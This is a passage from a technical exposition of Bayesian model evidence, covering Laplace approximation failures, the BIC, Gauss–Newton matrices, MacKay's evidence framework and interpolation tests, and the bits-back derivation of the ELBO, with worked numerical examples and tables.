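The Laplace approximation can fail when the likelihood peaks at a boundary, as it does for the coin that lands heads ten times in a row. The evidence of the unknown-bias model is the integral of θ¹⁰ over biases θ from 0 to 1, which is 1/11, or 0.0909. The integrand peaks at θ = 1, where the log likelihood has a slope of 10 instead of the zero slope that the approximation assumes. Applying the approximation anyway, with the curvature of 10, gives √(2π/10) = 0.79, which is nearly nine times too large, an error of 2.2 nats.

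Changing coordinates to the log odds, φ = log[θ/(1 − θ)], removes the boundary, because φ ranges over the whole real line. Since dθ = θ(1 − θ)dφ, the integrand becomes θ¹¹(1 − θ), which has a smooth peak at θ = 11/12, where its negative log has curvature 11/12. The Laplace approximation gives 0.0838, only 0.08 nats too low. Most of this error comes from skewness, and the correction Δ reduces the error to about 0.002 nats, even with only ten observations.

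Chan and Zhang likewise replace a variance, which must be positive, with its logarithm before expanding. Even so, in three of 77 fits to stock returns, Δ was too large to trust, each time because of the variance of rare jumps. For those fits they recommend importance sampling, which estimates the integral from weighted random draws, using the same peak and curvature to choose where to draw.

Skewness affects the posterior itself as well as its integral. Katsevich (2023), in *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions*, derives a skew correction that makes the Gaussian approximation to the posterior an order of magnitude more accurate.

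Small errors add up across parameters. *Automatic Laplace Collapsed Sampling* describes a test with heavy-tailed priors in which the approximation understated the log evidence by 1.00 nats with 50 latent parameters and by 1.86 with 150. Estimating the heaviness of the tails from fourth derivatives at the peak cut the 50-parameter error to 0.17 nats. This kind of correction was not possible in a second test, where each observation depended on a parameter through a function that levels off. Large parameter values then fit about equally well, so the posterior has broad shoulders far from its peak. The overall error was 0.74 nats, but it reached about 20 for some values of the model's remaining parameter. Derivatives at the peak contain no information about the shoulders, so a correction based on them can wrongly suggest that the approximation is accurate.

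A Laplace expansion at one peak leaves out the volume under any other peak. *SunBURST* (2026) presents a GPU method that computes the evidence by finding the peaks and adding one Laplace term for each. This works if the fitted Gaussians barely overlap. If the peaks are copies of one another, MacKay's simpler correction is to multiply the evidence from one peak by the number of equivalent peaks.

Such copies are common in neural networks. In a network with one layer of ten hidden units, reordering the units leaves the output unchanged. With tanh units, reversing the signs of all weights into and out of any one unit also leaves it unchanged. Together these symmetries give 10! × 2¹⁰ copies, about 3.7 billion, so the correction adds about 22 nats to the log evidence. It cancels when comparing two networks of the same size, but not when the networks have different numbers of hidden units. The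 correction also assumes that the copies are separate. If a continuous path of parameter settings gives the same output, the Hessian is singular along it and a different approximation is needed.

### The Bayesian information criterion

The prior can be awkward to specify, and the Hessian can be awkward to compute. Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, proposed a criterion that uses neither. It subtracts ½d log n from each model's maximum log likelihood and selects the model with the largest result. This quantity multiplied by −2 became the Bayesian information criterion (BIC).

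It follows from the log-determinant penalty if H grows like nJ, where J is a fixed matrix, the average curvature per observation. Taking n out of the determinant gives

½ log det(I + nτ²J) = (d/2) log n + ½ log det(τ²J + I/n).

As n grows, the last term tends to ½ log det(τ²J), which is a constant as long as J has no zero eigenvalue. *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (2026) takes the same step for general priors. The criterion keeps the log n term and drops both the distance term and the constant, which depends on J and the prior width.

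Schwarz avoided calculating the determinant by bounding the log likelihood near its peak between two quadratics. He assumed independent observations from an exponential family, a class of distributions whose log likelihood has a single smooth peak, and compared models that restrict the parameters to linear subspaces. Integrating the exponential of either quadratic and taking the log gives the maximum log likelihood minus ½d log n plus a constant, and the contribution from parameters away from the peak becomes negligible. The remainder he discarded therefore stays bounded as n grows, for any prior density that is bounded and stays away from zero near the peak.

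A bounded remainder can still change which model is preferred. In the example of the unknown mean, the criterion gives 4.5 − ½ log 100 = 2.2 nats in favor of the free mean, or odds of 9.0. The exact odds were 8.6 with a prior standard deviation of 1, but 0.90, slightly against the free mean, with a prior standard deviation of 10. Kass and Raftery note that exponentiating the criterion generally does not give the correct Bayes factor, even for very large samples.

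The agreement is close at a standard deviation of 1 because the prior then contains as much information as one observation. With several parameters, the corresponding prior has covariance J⁻¹, so the volume penalty becomes (d/2) log(1 + n) and the constant vanishes. For such a prior, Kass and Raftery report that the criterion's error shrinks like 1/√n, under conditions that include true parameters close to the null values. An analyst who uses the criterion therefore implicitly adopts a prior of roughly this width.

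In one test, Chan and Zhang simulated 50 series of 1,000 observations from a simple volatility model and compared that model with two larger ones, each with one extra parameter. The median log Bayes factors in favor of the simple model were 4.1 and 3.3 nats. The BIC penalty for one parameter is ½ log 1,000 = 3.5 nats, so in this test it is close to the typical log Bayes factor.

The criterion is a poor guide when directions differ greatly in sharpness. In the three-direction example with n = 100, its penalty is 1.5 log 100 = 6.908 nats. This nearly equals the true penalty of 6.918, but only by accident. The criterion assigns 2.303 nats to every parameter, whereas the true penalties are 4.605, 2.308 and 0.005. Removing the flat direction would reduce the penalty by 2.303 nats under the criterion but by only 0.005 under the full formula. With a million observations, the three true penalties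 become 9.210, 6.908 and 2.308, for a total of 18.43 against the criterion's 20.72. The true total minus the criterion's is now close to its limit, ½ log det(τ²J), which is −2.30 here.

The choice of n also requires care. n should be the rate at which the Hessian grows, and Kass and Raftery give examples where this differs from the obvious count. For a contingency table, n is the total count rather than the number of cells. In survival analysis, Raftery and coauthors used the number of deaths rather than the number of patients.

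The main rival in 1978 was Hirotugu Akaike's criterion, which subtracts d instead of ½d log n. Schwarz's penalty is larger for eight or more observations. Schwarz argued that, under his assumptions, Akaike's criterion could not be optimal in large samples.

### Negative curvature and the Gauss–Newton matrix

At a peak of the posterior, A cannot have a negative eigenvalue, but H can, because the prior adds 1/τ² to each eigenvalue. The reason is clearest for squared error. If a model's output is y(w), the target is t and the noise variance is σ², one observation contributes

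[∇y∇yᵀ − (t − y)∇∇y] / σ²

to H. The first term is built from first derivatives and never has a negative eigenvalue. The second multiplies the residual by the curvature of the output, and can have either sign. In a linear model the second derivatives are zero and only the first term remains. A neural network multiplies weights from successive layers, so its output is curved.

Even a network with only two weights can have a negative eigenvalue in H. Suppose its output is w₁w₂, with a single target of 1, noise variance 1 and prior variance 4/3. The posterior has a peak at (½, ½), where the residual is ¾. The eigenvalues of H there are 0.75 and −0.25, which contribute 0.347 and −0.203 nats to the penalty. The second contribution is negative because the fitted Gaussian is wider than the prior in that direction. One observation is far too few for the Laplace approximation to be accurate here,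 but the example shows how a negative eigenvalue reduces the penalty. At (0, 0), a saddle point where an optimizer might stall, A itself has one negative eigenvalue, so its determinant is negative and has no real logarithm.

The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps only the first term. In the example, it gives a penalty of 0.255 nats at the peak, instead of 0.144, and zero at the saddle. The replacement is accurate if the residuals are small or the output is nearly linear over the width of the posterior. Yoko and Polifke (2026), in *Bayesian Inference of Flame Impulse Responses*, use this matrix to choose how many pulses describe a flame's response to sound, and select three for their simulated burner. They warn that the matrix gives a biased posterior covariance if a model is strongly nonlinear and also fits poorly. To correct this, they suggest computing the missing term once, by finite differences,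 after finding the peak.

For other losses, the generalized version inserts the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs between the two first derivatives. That factor is never negative for squared error or for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification. Dhahri, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Shaving Weights with Occam's Razor*, use this matrix in the Laplace evidence of neural networks, further reduced to its diagonal or to one structured block per layer. They adjust the prior variances during training to raise the evidence, which pushes unneeded weights toward zero. An image classifier trained this way kept 90% accuracy after they removed 95% of its weights, compared with 38% for one trained ordinarily and pruned by the same rule. The approximation is evidently good enough to identify expendable weights, though pruning accuracy does not measure the approximation's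 error in nats.

For a network with a single output, the Gauss–Newton matrix is a sum of n matrices, one per data point, that each have at most one nonzero eigenvalue, so it has at most n nonzero eigenvalues however many weights the network has. With a million weights and 10,000 data points, at least 990,000 directions add nothing to the log-determinant penalty, while the BIC would add 4.6 nats for each of them.

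## Effective parameters and MacKay's interpolation tests of 1992

The log determinant penalizes a wide prior, and it can also be used to choose the prior's width. Widening the prior reduces the penalty for parameters far from its center but increases the penalty for the volume lost in going from prior to posterior. The evidence is highest where these two effects balance. Stephen Gull and John Skilling developed this method, partly for reconstructing images, and MacKay reviewed it in 1992 alongside a set of curve-fitting tests.

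### The condition for the prior width

Let α stand for the prior precision, 1/τ². The terms of the log evidence that depend on α are

log P(D | w_MP, M) − ½α|w_MP|² − ½ log det(H + αI) + (d/2) log α.

Changing α also moves w_MP. But w_MP maximizes the sum of the first two terms, so a small movement does not change that sum to first order. Setting the derivative to zero, with H held constant, gives

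−½|w_MP|² − ½ Σ 1/(λᵢ + α) + d/(2α) = 0.

Multiplying by 2α and using 1 − α/(λᵢ + α) = λᵢ/(λᵢ + α) leads to MacKay's condition:

|w_MP|²/τ² = Σ τ²λᵢ/(1 + τ²λᵢ) = γ.

The sum γ is the effective number of parameters defined earlier. Each direction's fraction is the proportion of its prior variance that the data remove. For the eigenvalues 10,000, 100 and 0.01, in units of 1/τ², the fractions are 0.9999, 0.990 and 0.0099, so γ is about 2.00 out of 3. The value of γ depends on the prior as well as the data. If τ² were a hundred times larger, the third fraction would be ½ and γ would rise to 2.50.

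The same sum is the derivative of Σ log(1 + τ²λᵢ) with respect to log τ², because each term has derivative τ²λᵢ/(1 + τ²λᵢ). The log-determinant penalty therefore grows at a rate of γ/2 nats per unit of log τ².

The condition can be written as τ² = |w_MP|²/γ, which estimates a variance from γ samples. The prior keeps the fitted values near zero in directions that the data leave undetermined, so these values contain no information about how widely the parameters vary. Dividing by d instead of γ would count those directions and make the prior too narrow.

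Since w_MP and γ both depend on τ², one solves the condition by repeated updating. In the straight-line example, starting from τ² = 1, |w_MP|² is 54.2 and γ is 1.73, so the first update gives τ² = 31.3. The next two give 48.7 and 49.0, where τ² settles. The log evidence there is −10.67, compared with −42.53 at τ² = 1 and −10.87 at τ² = 100. MacKay shows that the uncertainty in log τ² is about √(2/γ), which is 1.0 here, or a factor of e in τ² in either direction. This is why roughly doubling τ² to 100 lowers the log evidence by only 0.2 nats.

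*Joint Model and Data Sparsification via the Marginal Likelihood* (2026) derives the same rule from expectation–maximization, a general algorithm for fitting models with unobserved quantities. The algorithm replaces |w_MP|² with the posterior average of |w|², which is |w_MP|² + τ²(d − γ), and divides by d. The two rules agree at a fixed point. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) found that MacKay's update reached the evidence maximum in two steps for a small neural network with a linearized output.

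The evidence does not always have a maximum at a nonzero prior width. For the unknown mean, the condition for a maximum reduces to τ² = (average)² − 1/n. With 100 observations and an average of 0.3, this gives a prior standard deviation of 0.28 and odds of 18 for the free mean, the ceiling mentioned earlier. If the average is less than one standard error from zero, the right-hand side is negative, so the evidence is highest at zero width and the updates shrink the prior width toward zero.

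At the best width, the distance penalty is exactly γ/2. In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, MacKay adds the volume penalty, assuming τ²λ is about n/γ in every well-determined direction, and gets a total of ½[γ log(n/γ) + γ]. This is similar to the BIC penalty, but with γ in place of the number of parameters. John Moody's formula for predicting test error, published at about the same time, also uses γ in place of the parameter count.

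### The noise level

A similar condition determines the noise variance σ² when it is unknown. The Hessian is proportional to 1/σ², so differentiating the log evidence with respect to log σ² again produces γ:

Σ (tᵢ − yᵢ)²/σ² = n − γ,

where yᵢ is the fitted value for observation tᵢ. The left-hand side is the misfit. Its expected value would be n if the fitted curve were the true one, but a fitted curve also follows some of the noise. Each well-determined parameter absorbs about one unit of misfit, while a poorly determined one absorbs almost none. The familiar correction for a sample variance, which divides by n − 1 after estimating the mean, is the case γ = 1.

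Older rules set the misfit to n or to n − d. The second rule fails when there are as many parameters as data points, but n − γ still works because the prior keeps γ below n. When both conditions hold, the misfit and |w_MP|²/τ² add up to n. MacKay fixed the noise at its true value throughout these experiments, so he did not test the noise estimate.

### Two data sets and several families of curves

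MacKay's data set X had 37 noisy points, unevenly spaced along a curve with abrupt changes in slope. Data set Y came from a smoother curve, a quadratic multiplied by a bell-shaped function. This curve belongs to the Hermite family, so one of the candidate models for Y was true.

All the models except the neural networks summed fixed basis functions with adjustable coefficients. The Legendre polynomials are orthogonal over an interval. The radial basis functions were identical, equally spaced bumps, either Gaussian or the heavier-tailed Cauchy. The splines were sums of sine and cosine waves whose coefficients had prior variance proportional to 1/hᵖ at frequency h, so a larger p gave a smoother curve, and p = 4 gave the usual cubic spline. MacKay also included preliminary results for small neural networks, whose basis functions adapt to the data. For each model, he chose the prior width that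 maximized the evidence, then integrated over the width using a Gaussian approximation in log α.

| Model | Log evidence, X | Log evidence, Y |
|---|---|---|
| Legendre polynomials | −47 (38 terms) | 23.8 (11 terms) |
| Gaussian radial basis functions | −28.8 | 27.1 |
| Cauchy radial basis functions | −18.9 | 25.7 |
| Splines, p = 2 | −9.5 | 8.2 |
| Splines, p = 3 | −5.6 | 19.8 |
| Splines, p = 4 | −13.2 | 22.1 |
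| Splines, p = 5 | −24.9 | 21.8 |
| Hermite functions | −66 (18 terms) | 42.2 (3 terms) |
| Neural networks | −12.6 (25 parameters) | 25.7 (19 parameters) |

Only differences within a column are meaningful, because the evidence is a probability density whose value depends on the units of the data. For Y, the true family has the highest log evidence, 15.1 nats above the next best, which is a factor of more than three million in the evidence. The same family ranks last for X, 60 nats below the best spline. The best spline is smoother for Y (p = 4) than for X (p = 3). The figures for radial basis functions are uncertain by about 1 nat because the prior on the width of the bumps was partly subjective, but this is too little to change which model ranks first for either data set.

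The Legendre result for data set X looks suspicious because the best polynomial has 38 terms for 37 points. MacKay attributes this to polynomials being a very poor model of a curve with sharp corners. For data set Y, the best number of terms is 11, so the evidence is not always highest when there are as many terms as points.

As terms are added to the polynomial, the log evidence rises steeply to a maximum and then falls gently. The rise is steep because misfit accumulates over all the data. If a missing term leaves an extra error of one noise standard deviation at each of 37 points, for example, it lowers the log evidence by 18.5 nats, and twice as much data would double the reduction. An unnecessary term lowers the log evidence only by its own share of the Occam factor, about 2.3 nats if τ²λ = 100, and this barely grows when the data double.

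### Extra parameters without a penalty

For radial basis functions, the evidence rose to a plateau and stayed there, apart from small oscillations, as MacKay increased the number of bumps past 100. His explanation is that the width of a bump limits how fast the curve can vary, so packing the bumps closer together allows no significantly new curves.

Two identical basis functions show how the log determinant treats redundant parameters. A single function whose coefficient has τ²λ = 100 incurs a penalty of 2.308 nats. Replacing it with two copies, each with half the prior variance, leaves the prior over curves unchanged. The Hessian then has one eigenvalue of 2λ, for the sum of the coefficients, and one of zero, for their difference. The penalty is ½ log(1 + (τ²/2)(2λ)), which is again 2.308 nats, so the second parameter adds no penalty. Closely spaced bumps are almost copies of one another,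 and refitting the prior width reduces the prior variance correspondingly.

With the splines, extra terms brought a penalty under some priors but not others, a difference that counting coefficients would not reveal. At any point on the curve, the prior variance is proportional to the sum of 1/hᵖ over the frequencies h in the model. For p = 0 and p = 1, this sum grows without limit as terms are added, and MacKay found a penalty for extra terms. For p = 3 and above, the sum converges quickly, and he found no penalty. The case p = 2, where the sum converges slowly, fell between the two.

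### The expected log evidence of the true model

The success of the Hermite family on Y could be luck, so MacKay also gives a general argument, which he credits to Osteyee and Good (1974). Suppose model M₁ generates the data and M₂ is any other fixed model. The expected difference in log evidence is

∫ P(D | M₁) log [P(D | M₁)/P(D | M₂)] dD.

This is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, so it is never negative. On average, no false model can have a higher log evidence than the true one, although a false model can have a higher log evidence on a particular data set.

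For 100 observations with an unknown mean, the null model has an expected lead of 1.8 nats over the free-mean model with τ = 1 if the null model is true. If the free-mean model is true, it leads by an expected 47.7 nats. This lead is much larger because most means drawn from that prior are many standard errors from zero.

The average is over the parameters as well as the noise, because "M₁ is true" means that the parameters came from M₁'s prior. In an example of Skilling's, a flexible model had higher evidence than the true one, and MacKay suspects that the true parameters were untypical of the prior. A false model can also have higher evidence in the unknown-mean example. Suppose the true mean is always 0.1, which is untypically small for a prior with standard deviation 1. With 100 observations, the log evidence for the false null model is higher by 1.3 nats on average. With 1,000, the log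 evidence for the free-mean model is higher by 2.0 nats. MacKay says that more data usually correct such a bias.

MacKay also recommends using the theorem to check software. To test a program that computes the evidence for two models, one can simulate many data sets from each model. If the program favors the false model on average, it contains an error.

### Evidence and test error

The theorem concerns which model generated the data, but users often want the model with the lowest error on new data. In MacKay's tests, the evidence and the test error mostly agreed. They ranked the spline models in a similar order on a test set of 90 points from the same source as X. For a model with 60 Cauchy functions, the estimate of α from the evidence was 2.5, with an interval from 1.3 to 5.0. This was between the values that minimized the error on two separate test sets.

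In *On the Use of Evidence in Neural Networks*, Wolpert considers this a weak test because the test error was almost the same for any α across three orders of magnitude around 2.5, so a much worse method of choosing α would also have passed. The objection is fair for the choice of α but does not apply to the comparison of splines, where the test errors differed more clearly.

MacKay gives five reasons why evidence and test error can disagree:

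1. Test error is noisy. The two test sets were each more than twice as large as the training set, yet their best values of log α differed by more than the width of the interval from the evidence.
2. The evidence expresses degrees of plausibility, so the most probable model will sometimes not be the best one.
3. Two models can make the same predictions with different Occam factors. For the unknown mean, priors with standard deviations of 1 and 10 give fitted values of 0.297 and 0.300, but their evidences differ by a factor of 9.5.
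4. Test error usually measures only the single best-fitting curve, whereas the evidence depends on the whole posterior. MacKay expects a closer match with test error averaged over the posterior.
5. All the models may be poor. If the prior does not suit the problem, the width with the highest evidence is often not the one that predicts best.

MacKay considers the last reason the most interesting. He treats such a failure as useful because it shows that the assumptions need revision. He reports that in image reconstruction, setting α by evidence gave disappointing pictures, which exposed a bad prior that researchers then replaced. Wolpert objects that in MacKay's work on neural networks, the revision relied on the test set. A separate validation set would have been legitimate, but anyone who trusts one could use it to set α directly.

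Marion and Saad, in *Hyperparameters, Evidence and Generalisation for an Unrealisable Rule*, calculated how much the fifth reason matters in one case. They studied a linear model with very many inputs, trained on data generated by two linear rules, with the probability of each rule depending on the input. When the mismatch acted only as extra noise, maximizing the evidence still gave the best settings. When the mismatch made the average output nonlinear, the settings were not optimal, but the test error was only a few percent above its minimum even for fairly strong nonlinearity.

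The damage can be greater with other priors. *XMSE-Aware Adaptive Empirical Bayes Estimation* (2026) cites an analysis in which a prior with the wrong pattern of correlations, tuned using the evidence, gives worse estimates than maximum likelihood. The paper proposes a rule for detecting harmful priors from the data and moving the estimate back toward maximum likelihood.

### Choosing a prior after seeing the data

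Choosing the width of a prior by maximizing the evidence is a way to approximate an integral over all widths. MacKay writes that he was initially unhappy about fitting a prior to the data, which looks like cheating. He answers that the model's real prior is a mixture of Gaussians of all widths, weighted by a prior on the width, and that this mixture is fixed in advance. Bayes' rule then averages the posteriors for the different widths, weighting each by the probability of that width given the data. If those weights concentrate near one width, using that width alone gives nearly the same predictions.

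Wolpert agrees that the real prior does not depend on the data, and concludes that the method does not avoid subjective choices. This is correct, since someone still has to choose the basis functions, the Gaussian shape and the range of widths. He also argues that the approximation is unnecessary, because one can integrate over the width exactly and then find the most probable parameters. For a flat prior on α, the most probable value of every weight is zero, whatever the data. Wolpert calls this result silly but correct under MacKay's assumptions.

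MacKay, in *Hyperparameters*, replies that the peak of this exact posterior can be a very poor summary of it. In his example, four objects have measured values of 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8, each with noise of standard deviation 1, and their true values come from a Gaussian of unknown width. Maximizing the evidence gives estimates of 2.8, −2.8, 2.5 and −2.5, each uncertain by 0.9. Integrating over the width first and then taking the peak gives almost the same answer. Adding four unmeasured objects contributes nothing to γ, so the evidence method's estimates do not change. But the peak found by integrating first shrinks the first estimate from 2.8 to 0.04, with an uncertainty of only 0.11.

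A region of high probability density can contain very little probability if its volume is small enough. In a 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the density at the center is about 10²¹⁷ times the density in the thin shell that contains most of the probability. Narrow priors have very high density near zero, so they dominate the peak of the mixture even when they account for little of its probability. MacKay advises integrating over as many variables as possible and maximizing over only the few that remain.

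His defense requires the data to determine the width reasonably well. He suggests that a γ of about 3 is often enough, provided that the evidence has a single peak and the data do not grossly contradict the model. When γ is smaller, he recommends integrating over the width numerically as the last step.

The method can also limit the damage from a bad guess about the parameters themselves. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked language models for the likely coefficients of a regression, centered the prior on the answers, and set its width by MacKay's condition, with |w_MP|² replaced by the squared distance from that center. Fitting the width to the data cut the harm from a wrong center, measured against a zero-centered prior of unit variance, to about a quarter. But on their four main benchmarks with 20 observations, the language model's own widths gave slightly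 lower average errors than the fitted ones.

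## The log determinant as the cost of a Gaussian posterior, from 1993

In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp derived a closely related penalty from data compression. They wanted to keep a network from storing more information in its weights than its training data could justify, and they measured that information by the length of a message.

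### The price of a weight

Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that gives the shortest description of the data. Hinton and van Camp imagine a sender who knows the inputs and correct outputs of every training case, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender fits a network, then transmits its weights and its error on each case, so the receiver can reconstruct the outputs exactly. If both sides have agreed that an event has probability p, an efficient code reports it in −log p nats. With Gaussian distributions for the errors and the weights, and the same fine rounding for every weight, the message length is a sum of squared errors and squared weights, plus constants. Minimizing this length is the common training method called weight decay.

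Hinton and van Camp call the uniform rounding a terrible waste of bits, because a network may work just as well with some of its weights specified very roughly. Chris Wallace and P. R. Freeman had already found the best rounding in 1987. For a single weight, a grid with spacing Δ costs −log[P(w)Δ] to state the value, and the rounding error adds λΔ²/24 to the misfit on average. The sum is smallest at Δ = √(12/λ), or about 3.5 standard errors, which gives a message length of

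−log P(D | w) − log P(w) + ½ log λ − ½ log 12 + ½.

With several weights, ½ log λ becomes half the log determinant of the Fisher information, which is the Hessian averaged over the data sets the model would produce. *Asymptotic Theory and First-Order Bias of the Wallace-Freeman Estimator* (Makalic and Schmidt, 2026) derives the general formula. The log determinant was therefore already used before 1993 to measure the message length needed for precision. For the unknown mean with a prior standard deviation of 10, encoding the weight takes 4.78 nats, including the loss from rounding. This is 0.18 nats more than the exact Occam penalty.

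Hinton and van Camp's scheme removes this excess by replacing the single rounded weight with a distribution q over weights:

1. The sender uses a string of random bits to draw a precise weight w from q, to within a tiny tolerance t.
2. The sender transmits w using a code based on the prior, which costs −log t − log P(w).
3. The sender transmits the errors that the network makes with this w.
4. The receiver reconstructs the outputs, runs the same learning algorithm and obtains the same q. From q and w, the receiver can recover the random bits, which are worth −log t − log q(w).

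The receiver also recovers the random bits, so the net code length of the weight is the length in step 2 minus the length recovered in step 4. The tolerance cancels, leaving log[q(w)/P(w)], whose average over q is the KL divergence of q from the prior. For the unknown mean, with t = 0.001 and q equal to the posterior, the sender uses 10.13 nats and the receiver recovers 6.02, for a net length of 4.11 nats. Hinton and van Camp named this the "bits back" argument. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit the coding scheme to a 1990 paper by Wallace and point out that the recovered bits could carry a second message.

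In Hinton and van Camp's only test, a network with 521 weights learned to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 105 examples. They gave each weight its own mean and variance and fitted the prior, a mixture of five Gaussians, along with the weights. On 420 other molecules, the squared error was 0.286 times the error from guessing the mean. The ratio was 0.967 without a penalty and 0.317 with carefully tuned weight decay.

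But a network with nearly uninformative weights that always predicted the mean had an even shorter description than this one. Hinton and van Camp call this result "a serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of describing the weights. To avoid this solution, they started training with 5% of the weight cost and gradually raised it to 100%. The good result therefore depended on the training schedule as well as the penalty. In 2011, *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* extended the method from a few simple architectures to most neural networks.

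### The evidence lower bound

The expected length of the whole message is the average cost of the errors plus the cost of the weights. Minus this length is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO(q) = ∫ q(w) log P(D | w, M) dw − KL(q‖prior).

Bayes' rule connects it to the evidence. For every w,

log P(D | M) = log P(D | w, M) + log P(w | M) − log P(w | D, M).

Adding and subtracting log q(w) on the right gives

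log P(D | M) = log P(D | w, M) − log [q(w)/P(w | M)] + log [q(w)/P(w | D, M)].

The left-hand side does not depend on w, so averaging over q leaves it unchanged. The averages of the terms on the right give

log evidence = ELBO(q) + KL(q‖true posterior).

A KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the log evidence, and the two are equal only if q is the true posterior. Honkela and Valpola explain that, in coding terms, the divergence is the number of extra nats the sender needs when using q instead of the true posterior. The Laplace approximation can exceed the log evidence, as it did in the example of the ten heads.

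When the posterior has several peaks, a Gaussian around one peak misses the evidence under the others. For the network with ten tanh hidden units, this lowered the log evidence by about 22 nats. Honkela and Valpola consider this an advantage, because the exact evidence may favor a model for symmetries that make no difference in practice. But the ELBO then no longer approximates the evidence, which Bayes' rule uses to compare models.

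### The KL divergence between two Gaussians

The KL divergence is the average of −log p under q, minus the entropy of q. Suppose q is Gaussian with mean m and covariance S, and p is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. The average of −log p is then ½ log det(2πΣ) + ½(m − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(m − μ) + ½ tr(Σ⁻¹S), where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Subtracting the entropy, ½ log det(2πS) + d/2, gives

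KL(q‖p) = ½ [(m − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(m − μ) + tr(Σ⁻¹S) − d + log(det Σ/det S)].

For a prior with mean zero and covariance τ²I, this becomes

KL(q‖prior) = |m|²/2τ² + tr(S)/2τ² − d/2 + ½ log(τ²ᵈ/det S).

The four terms are a distance, a trace, a dimension and a log determinant. The distance term penalizes moving the posterior mean away from the prior mean. The log determinant equals the entropy of the prior minus the entropy of the posterior q.

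The trace and dimension terms partly offset this loss. Weights drawn from a narrow q around the prior mean have a higher prior density than typical draws from the prior, so they take fewer nats to send with the prior code. The two terms cancel if q is as wide as the prior. When q is very narrow, the trace term is close to zero and the dimension term reduces the description length by half a nat per parameter.

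### The best covariance

Widening q makes the weights cheaper but the errors larger. To find the best compromise, approximate the negative log likelihood by a quadratic around the most probable parameters w_MP, and center q there. The linear term averages to zero, and the quadratic term averages to ½ tr(HS). Adding the KL divergence gives the expected message length:

−log P(D | w_MP, M) + |w_MP|²/2τ² + ½ tr(AS) − d/2 − ½ log det S + (d/2) log τ².

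The trace combines the effects of the data and the prior, because A = H + I/τ². Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives A = S⁻¹, so the best covariance is A⁻¹, which the Laplace approximation also uses. If A has only positive eigenvalues, this is the unique minimum. If an eigenvalue is negative, as at a saddle point, widening q along its eigenvector lowers the trace term without limit, so there is no best covariance.

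At the optimum tr(AS) = d, so the trace cancels the dimension term, leaving

−log P(D | w_MP, M) + |w_MP|²/2τ² + ½ log det(I + τ²H).

This is exactly minus the Laplace log evidence. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (Balsubramani, 2026) does the same calculation for any inverse temperature β. If the objective is the average training loss plus KL/β, the log-determinant term is (1/2β) Σ log(1 + βτ²λᵢ/n). Setting β = n and multiplying by n recovers the ordinary penalty.

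### Where the γ/2 goes

The total matches the Laplace formula, but the KL divergence alone does not. Along each eigenvector of H, the posterior variance is τ²/(1 + τ²λᵢ), so the trace term is ½ Σ 1/(1 + τ²λᵢ), which equals (d − γ)/2. Here γ is again the effective number of parameters. Combining this with the dimension term gives

KL(posterior‖prior) = |w_MP|²/2τ² + ½ log det(I + τ²H) − γ/2.

The missing γ/2 appears in the misfit, because averaging over the posterior instead of using its peak raises the negative log likelihood by ½ tr(HA⁻¹) = ½ Σ τ²λᵢ/(1 + τ²λᵢ), which equals γ/2. Each well-determined direction takes half a nat off the description length of the weights and adds half a nat to that of the errors. The table shows both amounts in nats for the earlier examples.

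| Example | Distance | Log determinant | KL divergence | Rise in misfit, γ/2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown mean, prior standard deviation 10 | 0.0005 | 4.605 | 4.106 | 0.500 | 4.606 |
| Unknown mean, prior standard deviation 1 | 0.044 | 2.308 | 1.857 | 0.495 | 2.352 |
| Straight line, prior standard deviation 1 | 27.083 | 3.001 | 29.218 | 0.865 | 30.083 |

A difference of half a nat can change which model is favored. In the first row, subtracting only the KL divergence from the 4.5-nat gain in peak log likelihood would give odds of 1.48 in favor of the free mean, instead of the correct 0.90. The KL divergence should be subtracted from the log likelihood averaged over the posterior, whereas the Occam factor is the right correction to use with the peak log likelihood.

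If the prior width satisfies MacKay's condition, the distance term cancels the −γ/2, and the KL divergence exactly equals the log-determinant penalty.

### Posteriors without correlations

A full covariance matrix for a million weights has about half a trillion distinct entries. Hinton and van Camp therefore used a diagonal one, which stores a single variance per weight and treats the weights as independent. They warned that their cost function would overestimate the information in the weights if the noise in different weights was correlated, but they hoped that this would push training toward networks whose weights had independent noise.

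For a Gaussian posterior, the size of the overestimate has a simple formula. With S diagonal, the message length depends on S only through ½ Σ(AᵢᵢSᵢᵢ − log Sᵢᵢ), so the best variances are Sᵢᵢ = 1/Aᵢᵢ. Again tr(AS) = d, and the message is too long by

½ Σ log Aᵢᵢ − ½ log det A.

*The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) shows that this quantity is both the KL divergence of q from the true posterior and the amount by which q's entropy is lower than the true posterior's. It is zero only if A is diagonal. In the straight-line example the correlation is weak, so the penalty is only 0.02 nats too high.

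The error in individual variances can be a poor guide to the overestimate of the penalty. Margossian and Saul study posteriors in which every pair of parameters has the same correlation, ε. As the number of parameters grows, each variance in the best diagonal q approaches 1 − ε times its true value, but the missing entropy per parameter goes to zero. With 64 parameters and a correlation of 0.5, for example, q roughly halves every variance but overstates the total penalty by only about 1.6 nats.

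The diagonal penalty is much worse when parameters are redundant. Earlier, replacing one basis function by two identical copies, each with half the prior variance, left the penalty at 2.308 nats. With a diagonal posterior, the same change increases the penalty. Replacing a function with τ²λ = 100 by k identical copies, each with 1/k of the prior variance, doesn't change the model's predictions, but the diagonal penalty becomes (k/2) log(1 + 100/k), which grows with k.

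| Copies | Full penalty (nats) | Diagonal penalty (nats) | Variance of the fitted sum, full (prior = 1) | Variance of the fitted sum, diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 2.31 | 3.93 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 2.31 | 11.99 | 0.010 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 2.31 | 34.66 | 0.010 | 0.50 |

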